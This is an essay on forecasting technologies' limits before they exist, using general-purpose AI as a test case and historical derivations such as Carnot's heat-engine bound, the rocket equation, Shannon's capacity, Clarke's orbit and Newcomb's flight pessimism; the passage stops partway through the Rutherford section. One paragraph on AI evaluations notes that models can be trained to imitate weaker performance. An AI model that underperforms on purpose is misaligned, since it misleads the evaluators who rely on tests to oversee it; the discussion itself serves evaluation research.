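# Anticipating the limits of technologies before they exist: the case of general-purpose AI

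## What would it mean to know a technology's limits before it exists?

Technological forecasting is the attempt to predict what future machines will do, when they will arrive and how well they will work. Part of it is predicting a technology's limits, including what it will be unable to do and which of its good qualities will conflict with each other. Governments, engineers and investors act on beliefs about these limits, often years before there is a machine to test them on. For example, a government may plan its power stations on the assumption that nuclear fusion will come late or never.

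General-purpose AI can do many kinds of task across many fields, unlike a chess program, which does only one. It is a good test case because we can now check many claims about the limits of thinking machines against existing systems. People have made such claims since 1843, when Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer could originate nothing.

By December 2026 such systems write software, solve research-level mathematics problems and operate a computer through its screen. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that its model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and has helped to solve long-open problems in mathematics. The model also fills in online forms, updates customer records and installs and tests software. OpenAI reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of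 computer use, at roughly 40 minutes a task, so it still gets plenty of ordinary screen work wrong. In February the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts that grew out of an intergovernmental summit, described performance as "jagged". Leading systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still failed at some tasks that look simple.

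### Four kinds of limit, and tensions

A refrigerator left open in a closed kitchen warms the room, because it releases at the back all the heat it draws in at the front, plus the heat of its own motor. A better compressor cannot make it cool the room. This is a limit in principle, a bound that follows from physical law or a mathematical theorem and holds for every machine of a stated class.

An old-fashioned light bulb turns most of its electricity into heat because it makes light by heating a wire until it glows. This is a limit of one design, and an LED avoids it by making light differently. Someone who had seen only old-fashioned bulbs might think the limit applied to all electric lighting.

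A flaw in one design is easy to confuse with a limit on every design, because both can correctly explain the same failure. Deutsch (2012), in *Constructor Theory*, a proposal to restate physics in terms of which transformations can be brought about and which cannot, uses the example of a perpetual motion machine that does not turn. It is true both that the axle exerts too little torque on the wheel and that the machine would violate a conservation law. An inventor who understands only the first explanation will waste time trying to improve the axle.

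A resource limit comes from the supply of some input. A bakery with two ovens can bake only so many loaves before the shop opens, however good the recipe, and a third oven would raise that limit. For AI, the inputs include data, chips, electricity and money. A limit in use appears only once people and institutions adopt the technology. A car that does 200 kilometres an hour on a test track crawls through a city at rush hour because of the other drivers, and no test of the first car ever built would have revealed that limit.

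A tension is a limit in which two wanted properties conflict, so that more of one means less of the other. A larger window, for example, lets in more daylight but lets out more heat. The philosopher Karl Popper gave such claims a general form in 1944, when writing about social reform: you cannot achieve such and such a result without such and such an accompanying effect. One of his examples was that you cannot have full employment without inflation. Like other limits, a tension can be deep or shallow. Double glazing eases the conflict between daylight and warmth, so part of that conflict came from the single pane and not from windows as such.

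### The asymmetry of proof

From 1922 to 1924 Popper worked in Vienna for an old cabinetmaker, Adalbert Pösch, who had spent years on models of a perpetual motion machine. In his autobiography, *Unended Quest*, Popper recalls Pösch saying of the experts, "They say you can't make it; but once it's been made they'll talk different!" Pösch was wrong about the physics but right about the logic. One working example is enough to show that a machine can do something, but showing that no machine can do it requires ruling out every design, including those nobody has thought of yet, and even a thousand failed models can't do that.

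By the same logic, no number of failures can refute the claim that some machine will someday do the job, so optimists can be safe from refutation without having supported their claim. An optimist who offers no design has shown no more than a pessimist who offers only a list of failures. A design on paper can be enough if calculations from well-tested laws show that it would work. This is the aim of exploratory engineering, the analysis of designs that nobody can yet build.

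Deutsch sets a strict standard for what a working example must show. He counts a task as possible only if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately a machine could perform it or how well the machine could keep its ability to do so. A device that succeeds once in ten tries shows that success can happen, but it gives little evidence about whether anyone could make it dependable. Researchers who test AI have settled on a related but looser standard. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a definition under which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". Neither a lucky success nor a failure is therefore enough to establish whether a system has the capability.

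An AI system's limits are hard to establish even once it exists and can be tested at length. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can establish a minimum for a system's abilities but never a maximum. A model's performance depends on how testers word the request, which tools they supply and whether they train it further, and no principled method exists for telling when they have got the best out of it. Scores on many benchmarks have gradually risen with the same underlying model because people learned to use it better. A low score can also be deliberate, since developers can train a model to imitate the performance of a weaker one, as *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) notes from earlier work. By that paper's account, a claim that a model cannot do something is only as reliable as the testers' efforts to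 get the model to do it.

Researchers can sometimes derive a limit on a technology's performance even if testing cannot establish one. Suppose that two exam questions need different answers but reach the examinee in exactly the same form. *What Lies Beyond Perception* starts from cases like this. The examinee cannot tell the questions apart, so it has to treat them alike and cannot reliably get both right. This holds for any examinee, including one that nobody has built, and showing it requires no experiment. But the limit depends entirely on the premise that the questions look identical, and it no longer applies if the examinee receives an extra fact that distinguishes them.

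Arguments about limits often go wrong when they reason from the part to the whole, or from the whole to the part. Deutsch conjectures that if every task in a network is possible, and each task's output is a valid input for the next, then the whole network is possible. The converse is false, because a possible task can consist of impossible ones. Raising a lift cabin with no source of energy is impossible, and so is lowering one with nowhere for the energy to go. But if two equal cabins hang from one pulley, then, friction aside, one can rise as the other descends. So proving that a step cannot happen by itself is not enough to show that a machine containing that step cannot work.

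### How to state a limit so that someone can test it

A checkable claim about a technology's limits has the form "no machine of class C can do task T, given assumptions A and resources R."

The class is the set of machines the claim covers, which could be every physical device, every digital computer or only the systems on sale this year. The task specifies the inputs and the required outputs. Deutsch defines a task as a set of pairs, each joining a permitted starting state to a permitted result, and leaves the machine's behaviour on all other inputs undefined. For example, if the task is playing chess, a program that crashes when given a crossword has not failed at the task.

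When one assumption behind a limit is obvious, people tend to overlook the others. Deutsch points out that ruling out perpetual motion takes more than conservation of energy, the reason most people would give. Under conservation alone, a system could feed energy to its surroundings forever while its own energy fell further and further below zero, and the total would never change. This cannot happen because energy also has a lowest level.

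Whether a machine is capable of a task can depend on which resources count as inputs. A device that does its job until its battery runs flat was never capable of the task by Deutsch's strict definition, which requires every run to leave the machine able to do the next one. But if a charged battery counts as one of the inputs the user supplies each time, the device without its battery may be capable. Similarly, a machine plugged into the wall is not a perpetual motion machine, however long it runs, because its electricity is an input.

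A claim such as "AI can't really program on its own" leaves all four blanks empty. Someone who held that view at the start of 2025 might have filled them in like this:

> No AI agent built on a language model (C) can, without help, succeed at least 80% of the time on most coding tasks that take a skilled programmer half an hour (T), if it is trained with methods in use at the start of 2025 (A) and costs no more per task than the programmer's pay for that half hour (R).

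This wording is clumsier, but evidence can now count against it. In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report found that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. That finding would have refuted a claim that agents could do no such tasks. Because the claim says "most", the finding challenges it without refuting it. The report also attributes a growing share of the recent gains to techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, some of which let the model use more computing power. A defender of the claim could therefore ask whether those gains violated the assumption about methods or exceeded the cap on the budget, and researchers could check.

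Each condition added to a claim about a technology's limits makes the claim easier to defend but less useful. For example, "No AI of 2025 could do this on 2025 hardware" may be true but useless to anyone planning for 2030.

### Popper's argument, and what one can know anyway

An old argument holds that this kind of foresight is impossible. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper argued against historicism, his name for the belief that laws of history let us predict the future, with Marxism as the leading example. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that no rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history, and that a theory that sets out to do so has the wrong aim.

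The whole argument depends on the claim about knowledge, which Popper defends on the grounds that we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow. Somebody in 1957 with a clear idea of the internet and how it would work would have been making a discovery rather than predicting one. Popper granted that this falls short of a logical proof, and referred readers to a separate argument, published in 1982, that no scientific predictor, human or calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

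Inventions are a kind of knowledge, so the argument applies fully to technology. It also applies to pessimists, because anyone who says that nobody will ever overcome some obstacle is predicting that a certain piece of knowledge will never be discovered.

*Popper and the Course of History*, an essay in the Mises Institute's magazine Mises Wire, objects that Popper wins his argument by definition. If "future knowledge" means what we do not know now, then we cannot know it now, but it does not follow that there is any. In the same way, a professor cannot show that students will miss some exam questions by pointing out that nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. The objection seems logically right but matters little in practice, since the essayist would still bet that things unknown today will shape the future, and that is enough to make forecasting difficult.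 The essay also mentions in passing a case that is more useful here. Early in the twentieth century, some people foresaw television without knowing how to build a set. They knew what the invention would do but not how it would be designed, and Popper's argument applies to the design.

We can know what laws future inventions must obey without knowing what those inventions will be. Popper observed in 1944 that any natural law can be stated as a claim that something cannot happen, in the form of "You can't carry water in a sieve". Conservation of energy, for example, becomes "You cannot build a perpetual motion machine". *Tests of constructor theory* (2026) adds that it is impossible to send signals faster than light or to copy an unknown quantum state exactly, which physicists call perfect cloning. Such statements concern what could happen, whether or not anyone tries it, so they apply to machines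 that do not exist.

The philosopher David Miller (2023), in *Putting Science to Work*, explains why science is much better at ruling out inventions than at producing them. A scientific law typically has the form "if A, then C". An engineer wants C and needs to find some A that will bring it about, but no rule of deduction leads from C back to A, so the engineer has to guess. The engineer can then use theory to work out what else A would lead to, and if any of it is unacceptable, reject A without building it.

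There are exceptions, such as the law of the simple pendulum, t = 2π√(l/g), which relates the period t to the length l and the strength of gravity g. Anyone who wants a period of two seconds can solve it for the length, l = gt²/4π², and cut a cord of about 99 centimetres. Miller regards such cases as unusual. The common cold is more typical. Knowing that a virus causes it does not show how to cure it, but it does suggest that antibiotics will not work, and so rules out a large family of remedies.

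This reply succeeds, I think most readers of Popper would allow, but only on a condition.

Scientists sometimes revise the laws of nature as knowledge grows. Miller notes, for example, that Newton's law of gravitation is not universally true. What we know in advance about a technology's limits is therefore always conditional. If a law holds, no machine will do what it rules out. Revising a law can also add limits. Newton's mechanics set no maximum speed, but Einstein's relativity did, so engineers in 1850 were subject to a limit that none of them could have identified.

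The reply also applies to only some kinds of limits. It works for limits in principle. Popper's argument leaves room for some social and economic forecasts too, since it permits predictions that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. An estimate of what a known supply of chips or electricity would support can take that form. But the reply offers almost nothing for limits of a design. Finding a different way to build the machine depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, and an expert who rules it out without a law to support the claim has only past failures as evidence.

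## Which limits were worked out correctly in advance?

By the 1820s steam engines drained England's mines and drove its ships, but nobody knew how much better the engines could become. Engineers improved them mostly by trial and error, and some hoped to get more work from the same coal by replacing steam with air or alcohol vapour. In 1824 the French military engineer Sadi Carnot asked, in *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire*, whether there was a limit that no heat engine could pass. He proved that there was, and his proof covered engines that nobody had yet thought of.

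### The best possible heat engine

Carnot ignored pistons and boilers and kept only what all heat engines share. Heat passes from something hot, such as a furnace, to something cold, such as the water that condenses the steam, and does work on the way. An engine needs both, because if everything around it were as hot as the furnace, the steam would never condense and the engine would stop.

He then imagined an ideal engine in which no heat flows from hot to cold without doing work. Such an engine can run in reverse, like a refrigerator, using work to carry heat from the cold side back to the hot side. Suppose an ideal steam engine gets 100 units of work from a certain amount of heat. Run backwards, it needs 100 units of work to return that heat to the furnace. Now suppose someone invents an engine that uses alcohol vapour and gets 120 units from the same heat. The inventor could spend 100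 of them running the steam engine backwards, which would put all the heat back in the furnace, and have 20 left over. The two engines could repeat this forever, producing work without burning anything. Carnot took that to be impossible, so he concluded that no engine working between the same two temperatures can get more work from the same heat than the ideal one, whatever fluid it uses.

He had no formula for the limit. Later physicists found one, using a temperature scale that starts at absolute zero:

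> efficiency = 1 − Tc/Th

Efficiency is the share of the heat that becomes work, Th is the temperature of the hot side and Tc that of the cold side, both in kelvins. For a furnace at 600 K (327°C) and surroundings at 300 K (27°C), the limit is 1 − 300/600, or 50%. Of every 1,000 joules that leave the furnace, at least 500 end up as waste heat. Smoother pistons cannot raise this limit, but heating the furnace to 900 K raises it to 67%.

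Carnot's proof does not depend on any property of steam, so the limit also applies to petrol engines and gas turbines. Rudolf Diesel, born 34 years after Carnot published, set out in 1892 to design an engine around Carnot's ideal cycle. The limit does not apply to fuel cells, which turn chemical energy into electricity without first turning it into heat.

Carnot reached this result with a mistaken theory of heat. He thought heat was a fluid that passes through an engine undiminished, but a real engine turns some of the heat it receives into work. He argued that the two coupled engines were impossible because they would create work from nothing. In 1850 the German physicist Rudolf Clausius repaired the proof by showing that they would instead move heat from the cold side to the hot side with no work to drive it, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. Carnot's limit still held because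 the proof needed only that the coupled engines be impossible.

### The fuel a rocket needs

Konstantin Tsiolkovskiy taught school in the small Russian town of Kaluga and never experimented with rockets. In *Exploration of the Universe with Reaction Machines*, Tsiolkovskiy (1903) first considered other ways of reaching great heights. No balloon can leave the atmosphere, since it needs air to float in. A cannon as tall as the Eiffel Tower might in theory fire a shell to 300 kilometres, but the acceleration would make everything inside the shell weigh 1,001 times as much as usual.

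That left the rocket, which moves by throwing gas backwards. Momentum, which is mass times velocity, is conserved, so the rocket gains as much forward momentum as the gas carries away. If a rocket of mass m throws out a small mass dm at a speed ve relative to itself, its own speed rises by ve·dm/m. The same puff of gas therefore adds more speed late in the flight, when the rocket is lighter. Adding up all the puffs, from the full mass m0 to the empty mass m1, gives the rocket equation:

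> Δv = ve · ln(m0/m1)

Here Δv is the total gain in speed and ln is the natural logarithm. Logarithms grow slowly, so each doubling of the ratio m0/m1 adds only about 0.69 times the exhaust speed. Finding a fuel with faster exhaust is therefore a much better way to gain speed than carrying more fuel.

The American physicist Robert Goddard reported measurements of rocket exhaust speeds in *A Method of Reaching Extreme Altitudes* (1919). Gas left an ordinary powder rocket at only about 300 metres a second, because just 2% of the powder's energy went into moving the gas. Gas from smokeless powder, fired in a steel chamber with a tapered nozzle, reached about 2,400 metres a second. Reaching low orbit takes about 9,400 metres a second, including losses to gravity and air resistance, and the rocket equation then gives the mass ratio required at each exhaust speed.

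| Exhaust | Speed (km/s) | Full mass ÷ empty mass | Share left for everything but propellant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary powder rocket, measured by Goddard | 0.3 | tens of trillions | practically nothing |
| Gunpowder, on a generous estimate | 2.0 | 110 | 0.9% |
| Smokeless powder with a nozzle, measured by Goddard | 2.4 | 50 | 2% |
| Hydrogen burned with oxygen | 4.4 | 8.5 | 12% |

A gunpowder rocket would have less than 1% of its starting mass left for its casing, engine, instruments and cargo combined. A hydrogen rocket would have about 12%, which is tight but workable.

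This does not rule out solid fuels in general. Goddard calculated that an efficient powder rocket could send a small mass beyond the Earth's pull, and in 1961 the American Scout rocket put a satellite into orbit on solid fuel alone. Such rockets burn better powders than gunpowder and are built in stages that drop away when empty. The mass ratios of the stages multiply, so three stages with a ratio of 4.8 each give a total of 110, and no single stage has to be almost all fuel. The equation still holds for a staged rocket, but the assumption that a rocket must carry its empty casing all the way was wrong.

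Tsiolkovskiy was less reliable where he went beyond the equation. To estimate the exhaust speed of hydrogen and oxygen, he assumed that all the heat they release became motion, which gave 5,700 metres a second. At that speed, fuel weighing six times as much as the rest of the rocket would be nearly enough to escape the Earth. At the 4,400 or so that real engines achieve, the figure is close to twelve times, before counting losses to gravity. He also wrote that liquefying hydrogen posed no special difficulty. By the end of his life he considered hydrogen unsuitable because it takes up so much room and is hard to store, but large rockets have since used it as fuel.

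The same paper contains a forecast that was completely wrong. Tsiolkovskiy noticed that lighter elements tend to release more heat when they combine, and drew a smooth curve through the examples. He inferred that any elements lighter than hydrogen would release incomparably more energy, and he thought the ether, a substance then supposed to fill space, might consist of such atoms. There are no elements lighter than hydrogen, and there is no ether. He derived his equation from a conservation law, but he based his forecast about fuels on a trend that he had no reason to think continued past the last data point.

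### Messages through noise, and relays in orbit

In the 1940s engineers generally believed that the only way to send messages more reliably over a noisy line was to send them more slowly, for instance by repeating everything. Perfect reliability would then mean sending almost nothing. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, showed in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) that this was wrong. Every noisy channel has a capacity, a number of bits per second below which errors can be as rare as one likes. For a channel with random noise spread evenly across its frequencies, the capacity is:

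> C = B · log₂(1 + S/N)

B is the bandwidth, the width of the band of frequencies the channel carries, and S/N is the signal's power divided by the noise's. A telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as powerful as the noise can carry about 3,000 × 10, or 30,000 bits a second. No encoding method can make errors vanish above that rate.

Shannon's theorem states that no code can communicate reliably above a certain rate, and that good codes exist for every rate below it. Shannon proved the second part without constructing a good code. He considered codes chosen at random and showed that, below the limit, their average error rate falls towards zero as the coded blocks grow longer. At least one code must do as well as the average, so good codes exist. Engineers therefore knew how good a code could be decades before they had one that came close to the limit and that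 a machine could decode in reasonable time. In the early 1960s Robert Gallager, at MIT, invented a family of codes that could come close, but they needed too much computation for the machines of the day, and most engineers forgot about them. In 1993, 45 years after Shannon published his theorem, a group working in France presented turbo codes, which needed only about 12% more signal power than the theoretical minimum.

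Arthur C. Clarke's 1945 proposal for communications satellites mixed a derivation with a guess about design, and only the derivation was right. Clarke, later famous for science fiction, was then a radar officer in the Royal Air Force. The time a satellite takes to circle the Earth depends on its distance r from the Earth's centre:

> T = 2π · √(r³/GM)

G is the gravitational constant and M is the mass of the Earth. As with the pendulum, one can choose the period and solve for the distance. A period of one day gives about 42,000 kilometres from the Earth's centre, or 36,000 above the ground. A satellite at that height over the equator turns with the Earth, so it appears fixed in the sky. Three evenly spaced satellites could relay radio and telephone signals to nearly the whole globe. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI,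 counts Clarke as about 19 years ahead.

But Clarke pictured his relays as space stations with living quarters, and crews travelling to and from them on a regular rocket service. Radio equipment then used glass valves, which burned out, so it was natural to assume that someone would have to be there to replace them. The transistor was invented in 1947, and the communications satellites launched in the 1960s carried no crew. Clarke worked out the orbit from the law of gravity, but his prediction of a crew rested on the electronics of 1945, which nothing in physics required.

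### Exploratory engineering

Eric Drexler, an American engineer, called this kind of work exploratory engineering and set out rules for it. He described it as a study of "the timeless implications of known physical law".

An ordinary engineer wants a design that somebody can build soon at a reasonable price, but an exploratory engineer wants above all to be able to calculate the design's performance with confidence. If two parts would do the job and the better one is harder to analyse, the exploratory engineer picks the worse one. Exploratory engineers also leave wide safety margins. If a strut's strength is known only to within a factor of three, they assume the lowest value and make the strut thick enough to hold. Tsiolkovskiy instead assumed the best conceivable exhaust speed, 5,700 metres a second, and his fuel estimate came out at about half the true figure.

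The real machine will probably look nothing like the design, but if the calculations are sound, future engineers will be able to do at least as well. Exploratory engineering can therefore show that a claimed limit on a technology is too low, but not what the actual limit is. It also doesn't predict when the machine will be built, because the calculations don't depend on who will build it or when they will start.

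*Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion article in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, gives early work on spaceflight and Alan Turing's 1930s analysis of what mechanical computers could and could not do as examples of exploratory engineering. Quantum computing is a more recent example, since researchers have worked out algorithms and error-correction methods since the 1980s for quantum computers well beyond any they could build. The article then extends the method to idealised AI agents.

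Drexler has not always kept within these bounds. Edge's *Drexler's Law* records his claim that "physical technology evolves toward limits set by physical law". This is a prediction about what people will do, and no analysis of a design can support it.

### Molecular nanotechnology as a test

Drexler developed the method to study molecular nanotechnology, the building of complex objects by placing individual atoms or small molecules. The physicist Richard Feynman opened the subject in 1959 by arguing that known physics would allow all 24 volumes of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fit on the head of a pin. That modest claim has held up. *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* reports that in 2007 Israeli scientists printed the whole Hebrew Bible on an area smaller than a pinhead.

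Drexler claimed much more in his 1992 textbook *Nanosystems*, which analyses molecular machine parts and the factories they might make up. Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* (2022), a sympathetic magazine essay, describes one of the book's motors, which would turn 48 billion times a minute. The analysis also exposed problems that do not arise at ordinary sizes. An aluminium beam five atoms thick would be too floppy to use, so the designers turned to diamond. Electrons can jump a gap of up to three nanometres, so the wires in a molecular computer would have to be farther apart than their thickness suggests. A single cosmic ray can knock an atom out of place, so the machines would need spare parts or a way to repair themselves.

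Critics object that a consistent model of a machine proves little when nobody can say how to build it. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley made the best-known version of this argument in 2001. He argued that to place one atom, a machine would have to control all the other atoms around it. It would need many tiny fingers, which would not fit in the space, and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. He proposed a tool that would carry a reactive molecule to the right spot, where ordinary chemistry would complete the reaction, much as it does with enzymes in living cells. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, and that chemistry in water cannot make most of the materials Drexler wanted. In 2006 a panel of the US National Academies left the question open. It found that nobody could reliably predict how fast or how accurately such systems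 would work, and recommended experiments.

The defenders' best evidence is that molecular machinery already exists. Works in Progress points to the ribosome, which makes proteins in living cells by joining smaller molecules called amino acids into a chain. A human ribosome adds about two amino acids a second, whereas laboratory equipment takes two and a half minutes to add one. Drexler also proposed a path in which engineers would first design proteins that work as machine parts, then use them to build a second generation of machines from tougher materials that need no water. Scientists can now design proteins to order, which is part of the first step, but no one has taken the second.

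Defenders of Drexler's machines add that hardly anyone has tried to build them. When the United States set up its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, a planning document mentioned building large structures atom by atom. Once the programme began, it defined nanotechnology as the control of matter between roughly 1 and 100 nanometres, which included fine powders and coatings. *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* counts the programme among the results of exploratory engineering. If Works in Progress is right about where the money went, the programme's successes and its failure to build one of Drexler's machines are both weak evidence about whether such machines are possible.

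This reply shows that the claim has not been refuted, but it does not confirm it. A living cell proves that molecular machines can work in warm water when they are made of protein and constantly repaired, but not that diamond ones can work in a vacuum. Works in Progress similarly concedes that although birds showed that something heavier than air could fly, machines that flap their wings have never worked well, because flapping works best at the size of a bird. Deutsch's conjecture about networks of tasks implies that a molecular factory is possible if all the steps towards it are possible and fit together. Drexler's case has many such steps, and the evidence for most of them is still a calculation.

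Even a reader who accepts all of Drexler's physics learns little about timing. The economist Robin Hanson accepts it, but his *My Critique Of Drexler* points out that Drexler's conclusions are as compatible with several more centuries of steady progress as with a sudden breakthrough. Hanson guessed that the world had come 10–30% of the way in the 27 years since Drexler's first book, which would leave one to three centuries to go. Drexler's method gave him no help with the date, but he reportedly predicted in 1995 that complete molecular assemblers would exist within about 30 years, and that has not happened.

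### Adding assumptions about AI labour

A reader's comment under Hanson's post raises an obvious complication: his estimate of centuries assumes that human beings do the work. Some forecasters now expect AI systems to take over research and to deliver molecular nanotechnology, or spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light, within a year or two. Epoch AI argues that this debate has paid plenty of attention to how capable the AI will be and almost none to how difficult the technologies are. In July 2026 it proposed that some researchers revive exploratory engineering in three steps:

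1. Choose one technology and define it concretely, for example a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onward.
2. State assumptions about the AI: how many AI workers there are, how fast they think, how much computing power each one needs and what physical equipment they control.
3. Estimate how long these workers would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

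Earlier work covered parts of this. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg combined a probe design from the 1980s with a procedure for taking planets apart, and argued that humanity could, within decades, launch a project to settle the whole reachable universe. They did not ask how much sooner many AI researchers might manage it. Epoch AI could think of only one public analysis that includes assumptions about AI. In it, Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour, and found that the system could double in size in weeks.

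Epoch AI argues, much as Drexler would, that we can set a lower bound on what a mind far beyond our own could do, even if nobody can predict what it would do. If a billion AIs, each as good as the best human experts, could develop molecular nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion smarter ones could too. This seems right, but the same reasoning can't set an upper limit. If the analysis found that the billion expert-level AIs would fail, smarter ones might still succeed. The result would show only that the claim that AIs could develop the technology this quickly depends on their being smarter than the best human experts.

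The third step is also harder than anything Carnot or Tsiolkovskiy attempted. The rocket equation gives the fuel a rocket needs, but an estimate of development time also has to account for things like how many engines will fail before one works, which no conservation law can predict. The essay itself remarks that it is easier to show a plausible route to a technology than to say when the technology will exist. The third step also permits an estimate of resources, which is closer to what the method has done well.

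Epoch AI cites Tsiolkovskiy's rockets and Clarke's satellites to show that exploratory engineering can work, but admits that it selected them to illustrate the point. It adds that the record might look much worse if it included all the failed attempts. The same problem may apply to Carnot and Shannon, since people remember them because they were right. Nobody has a complete list of derivations about unbuilt machines, so these cases can show what a successful derivation looks like but not how often the method succeeds.

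### What the successes have in common

Each success relied on a conserved quantity, a well-tested law or a mathematical proof, and on few other assumptions. Carnot needed two temperatures and the impossibility of perpetual motion, and Tsiolkovskiy needed the conservation of momentum and an exhaust speed. Clarke needed only gravity and the length of a day to calculate his orbit, and Shannon needed a description of the noise to calculate capacity. Because the arguments had so few premises, other people could check them or find them independently. The British mathematician William Moore had worked out the rocket equation by the early 1810s, and Goddard and the German engineer Hermann Oberth each derived it again after Tsiolkovskiy, whose paper hardly anyone outside Russia had read.

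The mistakes came instead from premises about the equipment of the day, such as Clarke's valves, or from patterns that nobody could explain, such as Tsiolkovskiy's curve of chemical energies. Drexler's nanotechnology is an intermediate case. It breaks no known law, but it depends on far more premises than the rocket equation does, and many of them concern parts that nobody has made.

The successful derivations also contained no dates. The first rocket reached outer space 41 years after Tsiolkovskiy's paper, and codes took 45 years to come close to Shannon's limit, but neither man could have calculated those intervals from his premises. In a letter to *Wireless World* in February 1945, Clarke guessed that satellites that stay above one point on the Earth were "perhaps half a century ahead", but the first one was in place by 1964.

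## Why have experts declared machines impossible that were later built?

Clarke's mistake about crews did little harm because the orbit did not depend on it. But an expert's argument that a machine is impossible can depend entirely on an assumption about the equipment of the day. The conclusion can then be wrong even if the law used in the argument is correct.

### Newcomb's flying machine

In *Is the Airship Coming?*, a magazine article of September 1901, the American astronomer Simon Newcomb asked readers to picture two flying machines exactly alike, except that one was twice as large in every dimension. The larger has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times the volume and weight but only 2 × 2 = 4 times the wing area, so each square metre of its wing has to hold up twice as much weight. Newcomb concluded that the first successful flyer would be built by a watchmaker and would carry nothing heavier than an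 insect.

Suppose a model weighs 10 grams and its wings can hold up 40 grams at a certain speed. Enlarging it gives these figures:

| Scale | Weight of the machine | Weight the wings hold up at the same speed | Left for a load | Speed needed to carry a load in the original proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 g | 40 g | 30 g | 1 × |
| 2 | 80 g | 160 g | 80 g | 1.4 × |
| 4 | 640 g | 640 g | nothing | 2 × |
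| 8 | 5,120 g | 2,560 g | cannot fly | 2.8 × |

The sum is correct. What failed was the premise in the third column, that the larger machine flies no faster than the smaller one. Lift rises with the square of speed:

> lift = ½ · ρ · v² · S · C

Here ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, S the wing area and C a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle. A machine twice the size therefore needs to fly only √2, or about 1.4, times as fast. The nineteenth-century Scientific American article *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?* reported M. de Lucy of Paris's finding that heavier animals fly with less wing area for their weight. A fully loaded Boeing 747 puts about 750 kilograms on each square metre of wing, roughly a hundred times as much as the Wright brothers' first aeroplane did.

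If an aircraft's shape stays the same, the engine power it needs grows with its weight times its speed. Doubling its dimensions multiplies the weight by 8 and the speed by about 1.4, so it needs about 11 times the power. Newcomb reckoned that an engine of twice the size would give less than eight times the power, so this part of the difficulty was real, and only a better engine could remove it. He was thinking of steam engines, but a petrol engine needs no boiler. The one that the Wrights' mechanic built, with an aluminium crankcase, weighed about 80 kilograms and produced 12 horsepower.

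Newcomb also wanted a new metal that could make a sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick, as stiff as a board and weighing no more than a ton. The sheet's volume would be 0.4 cubic metres, so the metal could weigh at most 2,500 kilograms per cubic metre. Aluminium, already on sale, weighs 2,700. An aluminium sheet that thin is far from stiff enough, but the Wrights got stiffness from the structure, by stretching cloth over wooden ribs and bracing two wings against each other with struts and wires.

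He was more careful than his reputation suggests, because he stated his assumptions, which most people making such claims don't do. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quotes his claim that no combination of "known substances, known forms of machines, and known forms of force" could carry people long distances through the air. But wood, cloth, aluminium and petrol engines were all known in 1901, so the claim was false even under those assumptions. The magazine quoted it to celebrate a pilot who had flown from St Louis to New York.

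In October 1903 Newcomb published another article on flight. *The Prospects for Flying*, a newspaper summary of it, describes a machine that fits in a matchbox and can lift a button. Newcomb enlarged the machine on paper until it could no longer lift itself. He added that the effect of size reverses for things that float, because doubling a ship's dimensions multiplies its carrying capacity by eight but its resistance by only four. He therefore thought that air travel, if it came at all, should come by balloon. In a passage reproduced in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024), he also asked how the pilot of an aeroplane could ever stop, since without speed it would fall as "a dead mass". Pilots land by gliding down and losing the last of their speed just above the ground. The Wrights had already done this hundreds of times in gliders, and they flew with an engine eight weeks after the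 article came out.

### Rutherford's moonshine

On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, reviewed 25 years of work on changing one element into another. Nature's report of the meeting, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), records his warning that hopes of getting power this way were "the merest moonshine". His exact words are uncertain, and accounts differ on whether he was judging only the methods of the time. Badash (1986), a historical study of how scientists reacted to the discovery of fission, gives a version that limits the claim to "the means at present at our disposal" and to present knowledge. A biography from 1939 has Rutherford adding that people would probably never manage it.

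The limited version of Rutherford's claim was right. He was talking about reactions set off by a beam of protons from an accelerator, as the physics blog Backreaction (2011) points out. Nearly every proton misses, because the nucleus is tiny and its positive charge repels the proton. A proton with 0.7 million electronvolts of energy that does split a lithium nucleus releases about 17 million, roughly 25 times as much. For the reactions to release as much energy as the beam carried, one proton in 25 would have to split a nucleus, but fewer than one in a million did.

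This calculation assumes that an accelerator has to supply the energy for every reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin that spring, read about the speech in a London newspaper and thought of a way to avoid this requirement. The neutron, discovered the year before, has no charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could set off two more, and the accelerator would have to supply energy only for the first. One neutron would become two, then four, and after 80 rounds more than 10²⁴, about the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

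Rutherford knew all about the neutron. The Nature report even predicts that it will be a powerful weapon of research.

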